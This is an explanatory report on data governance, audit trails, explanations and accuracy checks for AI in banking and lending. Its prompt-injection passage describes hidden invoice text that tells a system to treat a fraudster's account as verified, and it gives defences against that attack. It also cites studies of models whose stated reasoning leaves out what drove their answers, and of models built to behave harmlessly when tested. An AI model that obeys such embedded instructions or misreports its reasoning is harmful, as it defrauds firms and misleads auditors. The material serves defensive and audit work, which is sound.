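A language model's inputs are harder to list than the fields of a loan application. They include the firm's standing instructions and the user's question, which together form the prompt, and often documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant passages in the firm's files and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The Financial Stability Board wants data governance to cover prompts, internal documents and other context, including when the firm supplies them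 to an outside company's tool.

Suppose an insurer keeps its 2024 and 2026 underwriting manuals in the same folder. The search program finds the old one, and the model accurately summarises a limit that no longer applies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats such retrieval failures separately from generation failures. The distinction matters in practice because a better model would still summarise the wrong manual. The insurer has to withdraw outdated documents, name an owner for each collection and make sure the search program enforces access rights, so that an employee cannot obtain a confidential file by asking the assistant about it.

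Standing prompts need the same change control as program code. If an employee changes "flag any doubtful invoice" to "flag only clear errors", fewer invoices reach a person, even though the model and the invoices haven't changed. In its final report, the FSB says that an AI agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new prompts or tools, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A test run before a prompt change is therefore weak evidence of how the system will behave afterward.

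Attackers can also put instructions in incoming files, which is known as prompt injection. For example, a fraudster might send an invoice with white text on a white background, instructing the system to treat the new bank account as verified. A clerk would not see this text, but software that extracts the invoice's text would pass it to the model. Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and have no fully reliable way to separate them.

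The company can remove invisible text, scan files for suspicious phrases and allow the model to return only fixed fields, such as the amount and account number. Some attacks will still get through, so it is safer to verify every changed account number outside the model, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. Checking text produced by the company's own AI tools also matters. The FSB gives the example of examining generated data for invented content before using it to train another model.

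### Drift

Even a feed that delivers every record correctly can become unsuitable for a model through drift, when the incoming data comes to differ from the data on which the firm built or tested the model. For example, a lender that trained its model on salaried employees may start to attract many self-employed applicants. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model's performance can decline in this way without any obvious failure, while standard technical measures such as processor and memory use remain normal.

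Credit analysts often measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). They divide an input or a score into bands and compare each band's share of cases now with its share in a reference period:

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a lender originally set four income bands so that each held a quarter of applicants, and that the shares are now 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

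| Income band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln(1.6) = 0.0705 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln(1.2) = 0.0091 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln(0.8) = 0.0112 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln(0.4) = 0.1374 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228, or about 0.23 |

Every contribution is positive or zero, so a rise in one band cannot cancel out a fall in another. The highest and lowest bands both changed by 15 percentage points, but the highest contributes almost twice as much because it lost more than half its share, a larger relative change.

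By convention, analysts treat a value below 0.10 as little change, 0.10 to 0.25 as a moderate change to investigate, and above 0.25 as a major change that may require a new model. Some use 0.20 as the upper threshold, so a value of 0.23 would count as moderate at one bank and major at another.

These thresholds are rules of thumb that don't account for sample size. With ten bands, comparing 100 new applicants with 100 old ones would produce an average index of about 0.18 even if both groups came from the same population. With 10,000 in each group, the average would be about 0.002.

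The index also does not show the direction of a change. If the shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, it would again be 0.23, although applicants would have become richer instead of poorer. It does not measure movements within a band or changes in how inputs combine, such as high incomes becoming more common among people with large debts.

A serious error that affects only a small group barely changes the index. Suppose that 4% of applicants are agency workers and that the supplier's update moves all of them from the third income band to the second. The index for the model's calculated income would be only about 0.01. To detect the error, the lender would have to calculate the index separately for agency workers, which requires somebody to think of that group first.

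The PSI also cannot show whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. If applicants' incomes stayed the same while rising rents made default more likely at every income, the index would still be zero. The PSI might not have exposed Metro's fault either, because the fault began on the system's first day and any reference period taken from the monitored data would already have lacked the same transactions.

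### What the rules require

Banking supervisors were concerned about data well before the current growth of AI. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, large banks could not quickly add up their exposures across the group. In 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, published principles known as BCBS 239. Under these principles, the most important banks should produce accurate, complete and timely risk data, including in a crisis, and their boards are responsible for overseeing this. The principles cover risk data and risk reports, not AI models specifically, but models often use the same records.

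Large banks have complied poorly with the Basel Committee's principles for risk data. The Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports supervisors' ratings of 31 of the world's largest banks, based on data from June 2022. Seven years after the expected date, only two banks complied fully with every principle, and there was no principle with which all 31 fully complied. Average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy of risk reports had fallen since 2019, though the Committee says stricter supervision might explain some of the changes. It blames the poor compliance on fragmented and outdated technology, underfunded programmes and inattentive boards. Several banks still had no complete data lineage.

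The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter with no new ratings, reports that data lineage remains difficult. It adds that better data management becomes more important as banks adopt AI, because the quality of AI output depends on the data. It advises banks, in the meantime, to treat results with more caution where they know the underlying data has weaknesses.

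Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, such as those that score individuals for loans. The provider must document, among other things, where the data came from and how people prepared it, look for gaps and biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. This wording allows for some errors, since no large data set is perfect, but a lender still has to show that it made a serious effort and that the remaining errors do not fall mainly on one group.

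Article 10 does not cover the live data on which the system bases each decision. Under a separate article, the deployer must ensure that this data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that the deployer controls it. Both articles will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Neither would have covered Metro's monitoring, even if it had used AI, because a bank's checks for money laundering are not on the list of high-risk uses.

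The Financial Stability Board's data practice covers training, testing and live use. The Board divides the work into stages, from assessing whether suitable data exists to monitoring for drift after deployment, and describes data preparation as the most resource-intensive. A firm that cannot inspect an outside supplier's data should examine the supplier's data controls or find another way to compensate. According to InfoCom, the final version still calls for data that is accurate, complete, consistent, reliable and secure.

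### Citigroup's unfinished repairs

Metro took three months to fix its time-stamp fault after learning about it. Repairing data across a whole bank can take many years, as the American bank Citigroup has found.

In October 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fined Citigroup's main banking subsidiary $400 million over weaknesses in risk management, data governance and internal controls. The OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered improvements. In July 2024, they concluded that progress had been too slow, and the OCC imposed a further penalty of $75 million and the Federal Reserve one of $60.6 million. The Federal Reserve criticised the bank's progress on data quality and its failure to put adequate compensating controls in place while the problems lasted.

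The OCC also amended its order to require the bank to show that it was devoting enough resources to the work. The OCC withdrew that amendment in December 2025 but left the 2020 order in force at the time.

These penalties concerned the bank's data and controls generally, not decisions by AI. They still matter for a bank that plans to automate more decisions, because money and regulatory pressure did not fix the problems quickly. A large bank may list the same customer under several names in systems acquired through mergers, and correcting one record can disrupt the reports and models that depend on it. Such a bank can start with the data behind one product and avoid automating decisions that use records it does not yet trust. In a PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 30% of financial firms named data quality and fragmentation as their largest obstacles to deploying more AI.

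### Good data, bad decisions

A firm can pass all these checks and still make poor decisions. If a lender trains a model on its loan officers' past approvals, and those officers treated some applicants unfairly, the model will learn to do the same, even if the records are complete and accurate. The attorney general made a similar allegation about Earnest's training data. Cleaning the data cannot correct this unfairness, so the lender has to decide whether past approvals are the right thing to predict.

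The cut-off is also a choice that data cannot determine. With the same model and identical, flawless data, one lender might refuse applicants at a 10% risk of default and another at 20%, because they differ in how much loss they will accept.

After the July 2019 repair at Metro, at least 99.7% of the transactions intended for monitoring reached the system. That figure doesn't measure how many money launderers the system's rules could detect among those transactions, which the bank could find out only by testing the results.

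## What must be recorded so that a decision can be audited?

A decision is auditable if an independent person can later reconstruct and test how it was reached. For this, the firm must keep an audit trail, which is a time-stamped record of the inputs, system versions, actions and human interventions behind the decision.

### Logs, explanations and justifications

A log records what happened. An explanation gives the reasons for a system's output. A justification shows that the decision was right under the law and the firm's policy.

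In the nurse's case, the log would show that the model scored her application and an officer confirmed the refusal. The explanation would be that a low income raised her estimated risk of default. Both would accurately describe how the decision was made, but the refusal was still wrong because the model had left out £1,100 of her monthly pay.

A firm can also justify a decision it cannot explain. If a fraud model blocks a card payment and the cardholder confirms she never made it, the bank was right to block it, even if nobody can say which signals produced the model's fraud score.

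### The record of one refusal

Regulators rarely list the fields a firm must log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the EU's AI Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and advises firms to work this out from the system's purpose and risks. A lender can start with the questions an auditor would ask.

Suppose that the nurse's lender also uses a language model to summarise each application for the officer, with passages from the lending policy. A sufficient record of her refusal would contain these fields:

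| Field | Entry in the nurse's file | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | Income received: £2,900; income used in the score: £1,800 | Whether the model used what the lender received |
| Data sources | Payslips, agency statement and credit file, with retrieval times | Whether the inputs match the originals |
| Model and prompt versions | Credit model 4.2, installed three weeks earlier; summary prompt 7 | Whether somebody tested and approved these versions |
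| Settings | Calibration file; the language model's randomness setting | Whether a rerun uses the same conditions |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy, section 3, edition of May 2026 | Whether the summary relied on the current policy |
| Output | Default risk of 20%; full text of the summary | What the officer could have seen |
| Confidence | Range of 16% to 25% | Whether the case was close to the limit |
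| Rule applied | Refuse at a risk of 15% or more | Whether the lender followed its own rule |
| Reviewer | The officer's identity, his authority and the screen he saw | Whether he could have changed the result |
| Override and reason | None | Whether he disagreed, and why |
| Time | Scored 14:02:09, opened 14:05:00, confirmed 14:07:15 | The order of events and the time spent |

The snapshot has to be a copy, because a link to the customer database would show the auditor current data, which may have changed since the refusal. The two income figures also need separate entries, since the auditor could not see the error if the system stored only one.

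*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), a prototype for assessing credit risk, stores the model, the data preparation steps, the calibrator, the explanation tool and the cut-off as separate files. A calibrator converts a model's raw scores into realistic probabilities. In tests on American loans, CredWise's calibrator reduced the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from about 29 percentage points to 6. An auditor who reran the model without it could therefore get a very different risk estimate for the same applicant.

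Firms tend to log AI systems more thoroughly than the people who oversee them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, similarly argues that an organisational chart is not enough to show oversight. The evidence must include a named reviewer, that person's authority, the event that triggers intervention and the route for escalating a problem.

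### Reconstructing the decision

With this record, an auditor who knows nothing about the supplier's update could find it in six steps:

1. She compares the input snapshot with the payslips and the agency statement. The £2,900 is correct.
2. She reruns version 4.2 on the stored inputs and gets 20% again, so the log describes the calculation accurately.
3. She notices that the model used an income of £1,800.
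4. She runs the previous version on the same inputs. It gives a risk of 11%, below the 15% limit.
5. She reruns version 4.2 with the income fixed at £2,900 and also gets 11%. The treatment of income therefore accounts for the whole difference.
6. She searches for every application since the update in which the two income figures differ, and rescores them.

The record also helps her judge the officer fairly, because it shows how little time he spent on the file and what his screen did not show.

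How much an auditor can check depends on her access to the system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditors who can only query a system and observe its outputs from those who can inspect its internal parameters. Auditors may also have access to code, documentation and internal test results. The nurse's auditor needs the old version of the model, but she doesn't need to see its internals. If the supplier has deleted that version, she cannot take the fourth step.

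### When a rerun gives a different answer

A conventional credit model normally gives the same score for the same inputs, but a language model may give different answers because it builds each one from word fragments, often chosen partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely fragment.

Even then, answers can differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With rounding to three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A supplier's computers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked a model the same question 1,000 times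 at zero temperature and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

A bank that runs its own language model could adopt this method. A bank that buys access to one usually can't, so it has to store the full output at the time. The auditor can still rerun the request many times to see how typical the stored answer was. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of ten answers that fall into groups of seven, two and one according to their meaning. They measure the disagreement as entropy:

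entropy = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.80

If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be zero. Entropy is more informative than the model's stated confidence, but it cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

Reruns also fail when a supplier changes the model without notice. Suppliers can often switch a product name to a new version, so the lender should request a dated version and log the identifier returned with each answer. It can also send the same 50 test cases every morning and investigate if the answers change. Neither measure lets the lender rerun a model that the supplier has withdrawn.

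### Logs that somebody has altered

After a complaint, an employee might be tempted to edit the log so that it shows a warning on the officer's screen. Chained hashes can reveal this. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code. Changing a single character in the record produces a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to construct another record with the same code. In a chain, each code also depends on the one before:

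code of record *n* = hash(contents of record *n* + code of record *n* − 1)

If the employee edits record 5,012, its contents no longer match its code. If he recalculates that code, record 5,013 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

An administrator with full access could alter a record, recalculate every later code and produce a consistent false chain. The lender therefore needs to send the latest code to an outside party, such as its auditor, at least once a day. A rewritten chain would then not match the code the auditor holds. Changes to a day's records would still go unnoticed if they were made before that day's code is sent.

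The chain proves only that nobody has changed the log entries since the system wrote them. It does not show that the entries were true or that the system logged every decision. To check for missing entries, the lender still has to compare the number of entries with the number of applications it received.

### How long to keep the record

A decision record contains details of a person's pay, debts and sometimes health, and the GDPR allows a firm to keep personal data only for as long as it needs them. But a firm that deletes records as soon as the rules allow may have no evidence to defend itself against a late complaint. In the United States, a lender must generally keep records of a consumer credit application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision, but the applicant has up to five years to sue for credit discrimination.

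The AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems also start on 2 December 2027:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists minimum fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely from physical features.
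- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for the deployer. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* gives way to other EU or national law, in particular on data protection. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

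Six months is too short a time to keep records of most loans, since a borrower may not discover a problem until years later. The GDPR leaves room for longer storage, because its right to erasure does not apply where a firm needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. This doesn't justify keeping everything forever, so a lender could keep full records while a claim remains possible and only anonymous statistics after that.

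A lender can delete personal data without breaking a chain that reveals every change. The usual method is to store the data outside the chain and put only a hash of each file inside it, calculated from the file and a long random number. When the data is due for deletion, the lender deletes both the file and the random number. If the hash were calculated without the random number, a computer could recover a date of birth from it in an instant by trying every possible date.

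### How SHAP divides up a score

A credit model with many interacting inputs produces a prediction without a list of reasons. Feature-attribution methods produce that list afterwards by dividing the prediction among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, one of the best known of these methods, in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a way from game theory to share a team's winnings fairly among players who contributed together.

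SHAP starts from the average prediction for a reference group of applicants. It then adds an applicant's inputs one at a time and measures how much each changes the prediction. Because these changes depend on the order, SHAP averages them over every possible order.

Suppose the nurse's model had only two inputs, income and existing debt. The average risk in the reference group is 8%. The model predicts a risk of 14% given only her income, 10% given only her debt, and 20% given both.

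| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 14 − 8 = 6 points | 20 − 14 = 6 points |
| Debt, then income | 20 − 10 = 10 points | 10 − 8 = 2 points |
| Average | 8 points | 4 points |

The contributions, 8 + 8 + 4, add up to exactly 20. CredWise's 18 inputs can be ordered in about 6.4 quadrillion ways, so the software uses shortcuts or a sample of the orders.

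The Financial Stability Board distinguishes local explainability, which concerns a single output, from global explainability, which concerns a model's overall behaviour. Evidence about one is not evidence about the other. Tiwari found that the overall ranking of inputs by importance was almost identical for loans from 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.996, but this doesn't establish that the explanation given to any one applicant was reliable.

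### Where SHAP misleads

SHAP describes the model's behaviour and takes the inputs as given, so it would correctly show that income added eight points to the nurse's risk but not that the income figure was wrong. It also does not show what causes default. A model may learn that people with a certain type of phone repay more often, but buying that phone will not make anyone more likely to repay.

The choice of reference group can change the main reason. Take a simpler model in which every £100 of monthly income lowers the risk by one point and every £1,000 of debt raises it by one point:

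| | The nurse | Average applicant | Average among those just approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income used | £1,800 | £2,600 | £2,000 |
| Debt | £6,000 | £5,000 | £2,000 |
| Points due to income | | 8 | 2 |
| Points due to debt | | 1 | 4 |

An applicant's main problem can be income when the software compares her with all applicants, but debt when it compares her with those who only just qualified. Both answers are mathematically correct, so the record should state which group the software used.

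Overlapping inputs cause another distortion. If a model uses income, income per household member and the ratio of debt to income, SHAP might give them three, three and two points. Debt, with four points, would then top the list, even though the three income inputs total eight.

Common versions of SHAP estimate the effect of missing inputs by combining one person's data with another's, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building models that discriminated when given real people's data but behaved harmlessly when they detected artificial cases. The explanations could therefore hide the discrimination. A lender would have to cheat to do this, and that risk is a good reason for an auditor to test outcomes as well as explanations.

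The Financial Stability Board advises firms to combine two or more methods rather than rely on any one as a standalone control. Supervisors also want their own tools. In Project Noor, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements is working with authorities from Hong Kong, Britain and Saudi Arabia to build a prototype that would let supervisors examine banks' models independently.

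### A language model's account of itself

The reasons a language model gives for recommending a refusal may not be the ones that determined the recommendation. When asked, the model will usually give a fluent answer, but it produces that answer as it does any other text, by predicting what should come next.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the calculations inside a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

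Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this record can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

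Other results from the same year are less alarming. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary questions without planted hints and measured how often models justified contradictory answers, such as that X is larger than Y and that Y is larger than X. The rate was 13% for one small model and 0.04% for the best. Suppliers have since replaced these models, and neither experiment used loan files. A low rate also does not prove that the written reasons are the real ones, because contradictions are only one sign of unfaithful reasoning.

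A bank should therefore log a model's stated reasons as part of its output and look for the actual reasons by experiment. If an assistant recommends refusing a company and cites a lawsuit, the auditor can delete the lawsuit from a copy of the file and run the assistant 20 times on each version. If the recommendation barely changes, the lawsuit probably wasn't the actual reason. The Financial Stability Board also wants firms to trace the intermediate decisions agents make and the tools they use, because an unsuitable sequence of actions can still produce a sensible final report.

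### Specific reasons for American applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to state its reasons. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones, and accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. It cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low.

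The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist when the listed reasons do not accurately identify why they refused an applicant. For example, if a model lowered someone's score because of where she shops, ticking "insufficient income" would be misleading. Two lawyers, Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the circular conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty. The official commentary on Regulation B offers some support for their view, since it does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

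The commentary also allows different ways of picking the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal, as the nurse's figures show.

The guidance has since become less settled. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents while it reviewed them, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). This did not change the statute or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. The CFPB has also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, including the removal of disparate impact, and none concerns the reasons for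 a refusal. In July 2026, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reported the agency's position that lenders that use machine learning must still meet their disclosure duties.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of a solely automated decision if they ask for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union defined this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit.

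An Austrian court had already found this explanation insufficient, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK appealed, and an expert advised that the agency should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different people received the same value. The expert said the agency should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check this information.

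On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The agency also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the assessment behind the refusal.

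If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law excluded access to trade secrets as a general rule, which a country may not do.

An explanation by comparison would have helped the nurse. If the lender had told her that it would have approved the loan with an income of £2,900, she would have seen at once that it had used the wrong figure. Such explanations are less helpful when many different changes would each reverse the result, because the company can choose which to mention. The company also needs the original inputs and model version to produce these explanations, so without a proper record it cannot reliably explain the decision.

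### Should lenders use opaque models at all?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that lenders and courts should use models people can understand directly. She reasoned that an explanation produced afterwards cannot match an opaque model in every case, because one that did would be the same as the model. She found that simpler models often predict about as well when the data has meaningful fields, such as income and payment history. A scorecard that adds points for each answer doesn't need SHAP, and both the officer and the applicant can check the sum.

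Defenders of opaque models reply that people judge medicines largely by trials, often without knowing exactly how the medicines work. Firms can likewise test a model's errors, compare its results between groups and keep the records needed to rerun a decision. A more accurate model may approve reliable borrowers whom a scorecard would refuse. Simple models also have drawbacks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

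The Financial Stability Board says that firms may choose a more explainable model if it performs about as well as the alternative. It accepts less explainable models in some fraud detection where they predict better. Where explainability is limited, the Board recommends controls such as stricter limits on use, comparison with other models, more testing and closer human scrutiny. If these do not reduce the risk enough, it says the firm should consider a more explainable system even if it performs worse. One large bank in the Board's case studies postponed a machine learning model for trading because it did not consistently beat the existing non-AI model and was harder to assess.

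For consumer lending, Rudin's position is the stronger starting point. Lenders often owe applicants accurate reasons, which tests of average accuracy cannot supply, and the evidence on reviewers suggests that adding human review is an unreliable substitute. A lender that prefers an opaque model should first build the best simple one it can and show that the opaque model's extra accuracy justifies using it. Fraud teams can justify opaque models more easily because cardholders usually report within days or weeks whether the bank blocked a genuine payment or let a fraudulent one through. Lenders get no such feedback on the applicants they refuse.

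## How is accuracy checked when nobody reads every output?

An auditor can use a good audit trail to work out why a particular decision went wrong, but somebody first has to point her to that decision. A company whose software makes 100,000 bookkeeping entries a month also has to find out how many are wrong, and what kinds of errors they contain, without reading them all.

Firms can test a system before they rely on it, check samples of its work, compare its totals with independent figures, run a second model alongside it, and track how its decisions turn out. Each method misses different errors, so a firm usually needs several.

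### Testing before use

In model validation, people independent of a model's developers test the model. They use cases that were not in its training data, because a model can do well on familiar cases by memorising them. For a credit model, they also need loans from a later period than the training data, because the model will be used to assess future applicants.

Suppose a validator tests invoice software on 1,000 past invoices. Two accountants first assign each invoice to an account without seeing the software's answer. The software agrees with them on 980, an accuracy of 98%. But it misclassifies nine of the 950 invoices for ordinary running costs (about 1%) and 11 of the 50 for equipment (22%). Equipment invoices are often the largest, so this is a serious weakness that can't be seen in the overall figure. The validator could approve the software for running costs only and send equipment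 invoices to a person.

A language model needs more testing than this. The validator has to run each case several times, because the answers can vary, and repeat the whole test whenever somebody changes the prompt or the supplier changes the model.

### What supervisors expect of banks

For 15 years, American banks based their approach to model validation on SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. It divided validation into three parts: checking that a model's design makes sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with what later happened. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew, including a 2021 statement on money-laundering models and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

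The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three parts and the idea of "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. Banks should validate models they buy as well as those they build, even if the supplier withholds the code or data.

The 2026 guidance is looser in other respects. The 2011 version expected banks to review each model at least once a year, while the new one leaves the timing to the bank. It also lets a bank use a model in urgent cases before validation is complete, if the bank takes precautions such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The 2011 version told banks to analyse overrides and treated a high override rate as a possible sign that the model needed revision. The 2026 version does not mention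 overrides, although they are one of the easiest warnings for a bank to collect.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says its guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management is unsafe or breaks the law.

The guidance covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that this left bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves. But CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were questioning banks about AI under existing frameworks, including the one for model risk.

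On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. The OCC recognises that conventional validation may not be enough for systems that produce varying outputs, change often or rely on another company's underlying model, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. It encourages tests for invented facts, hostile inputs and whether similar prompts produce different behaviour. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that validation at a single point in time is a weak check when a new prompt can change a system's behaviour.

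The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that the framework creates no new requirements and that banks do not have to assess themselves against it. An American bank therefore has detailed principles for validating its credit model but none written for the language model that summarises the same applicant's file, although an examiner may ask about both.

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), in effect since 17 May 2024, sets out five principles for managing model risk. The fourth is independent validation, and the fifth covers what a bank does about a model's known weaknesses, such as adjusting its results or restricting its use. The principles apply to any model that informs business decisions, regardless of the technology or who built it, and expressly include models used for financial reporting. SS1/23 counts a system with qualitative outputs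 as a model, whereas the American definition covers only quantitative estimates, so a language model that drafts credit assessments can fall under the British principles.

SS1/23 applies only to firms with permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* adds that all other firms must still manage model risk as they would any other risk. Since 16 April 2026, firms covered by SS1/23 have also had to assess their stress-test models against it, under the regulator's *LIAF01/26* (2026).

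Some banks and insurers doubt that traditional validation can keep up with AI. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said that trying to understand how the most complex models turn inputs into outputs was no longer tenable. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Firms have an interest in lighter validation, but their proposal would also require them to measure outcomes well, which is harder than it sounds.

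### What a random sample can show

Suppose that a share *p* of all entries is wrong. The chance that *n* entries picked at random are all correct is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a reviewer checks 300 entries and finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. To see how high it could plausibly be, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

If a random sample of 300 outputs contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 samples of this size would be free of errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound after an error-free sample of *n* items is about 3 ÷ *n*.

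One per cent sounds small, but in a ledger of 100,000 entries it is 1,000 mistakes. A clean sample also says little about rarer errors. If 100 of the 100,000 entries are wrong, a random sample of 300 misses all of them about 74% of the time:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ = 0.74

Larger samples help, but the work grows in proportion. At three minutes per entry:

| Entries checked | Hours of work | Upper bound if none is wrong | Upper bound if one is wrong | Chance of missing all 100 errors in 100,000 |
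|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 90% |
| 300 | 15 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 150 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error she sees, which few reviewers do. If she catches only 60% and finds no errors in a sample of 300, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.7%. The sample must also be random. The first 300 entries of the month may all come from the same few suppliers, and if staff know which entries the reviewer will check, they may take more care over those.

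### Large and unusual items

A firm can improve its chances of catching errors by focusing its checks where errors are likely or expensive. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 entries stand out because they are large, involve a new supplier or have a low confidence score, and that 60 of the 100 errors are among them. If the firm still checks 300 entries but takes 200 from this group and 100 from the rest, the chance of missing every error falls from 74% to about 0.2%.

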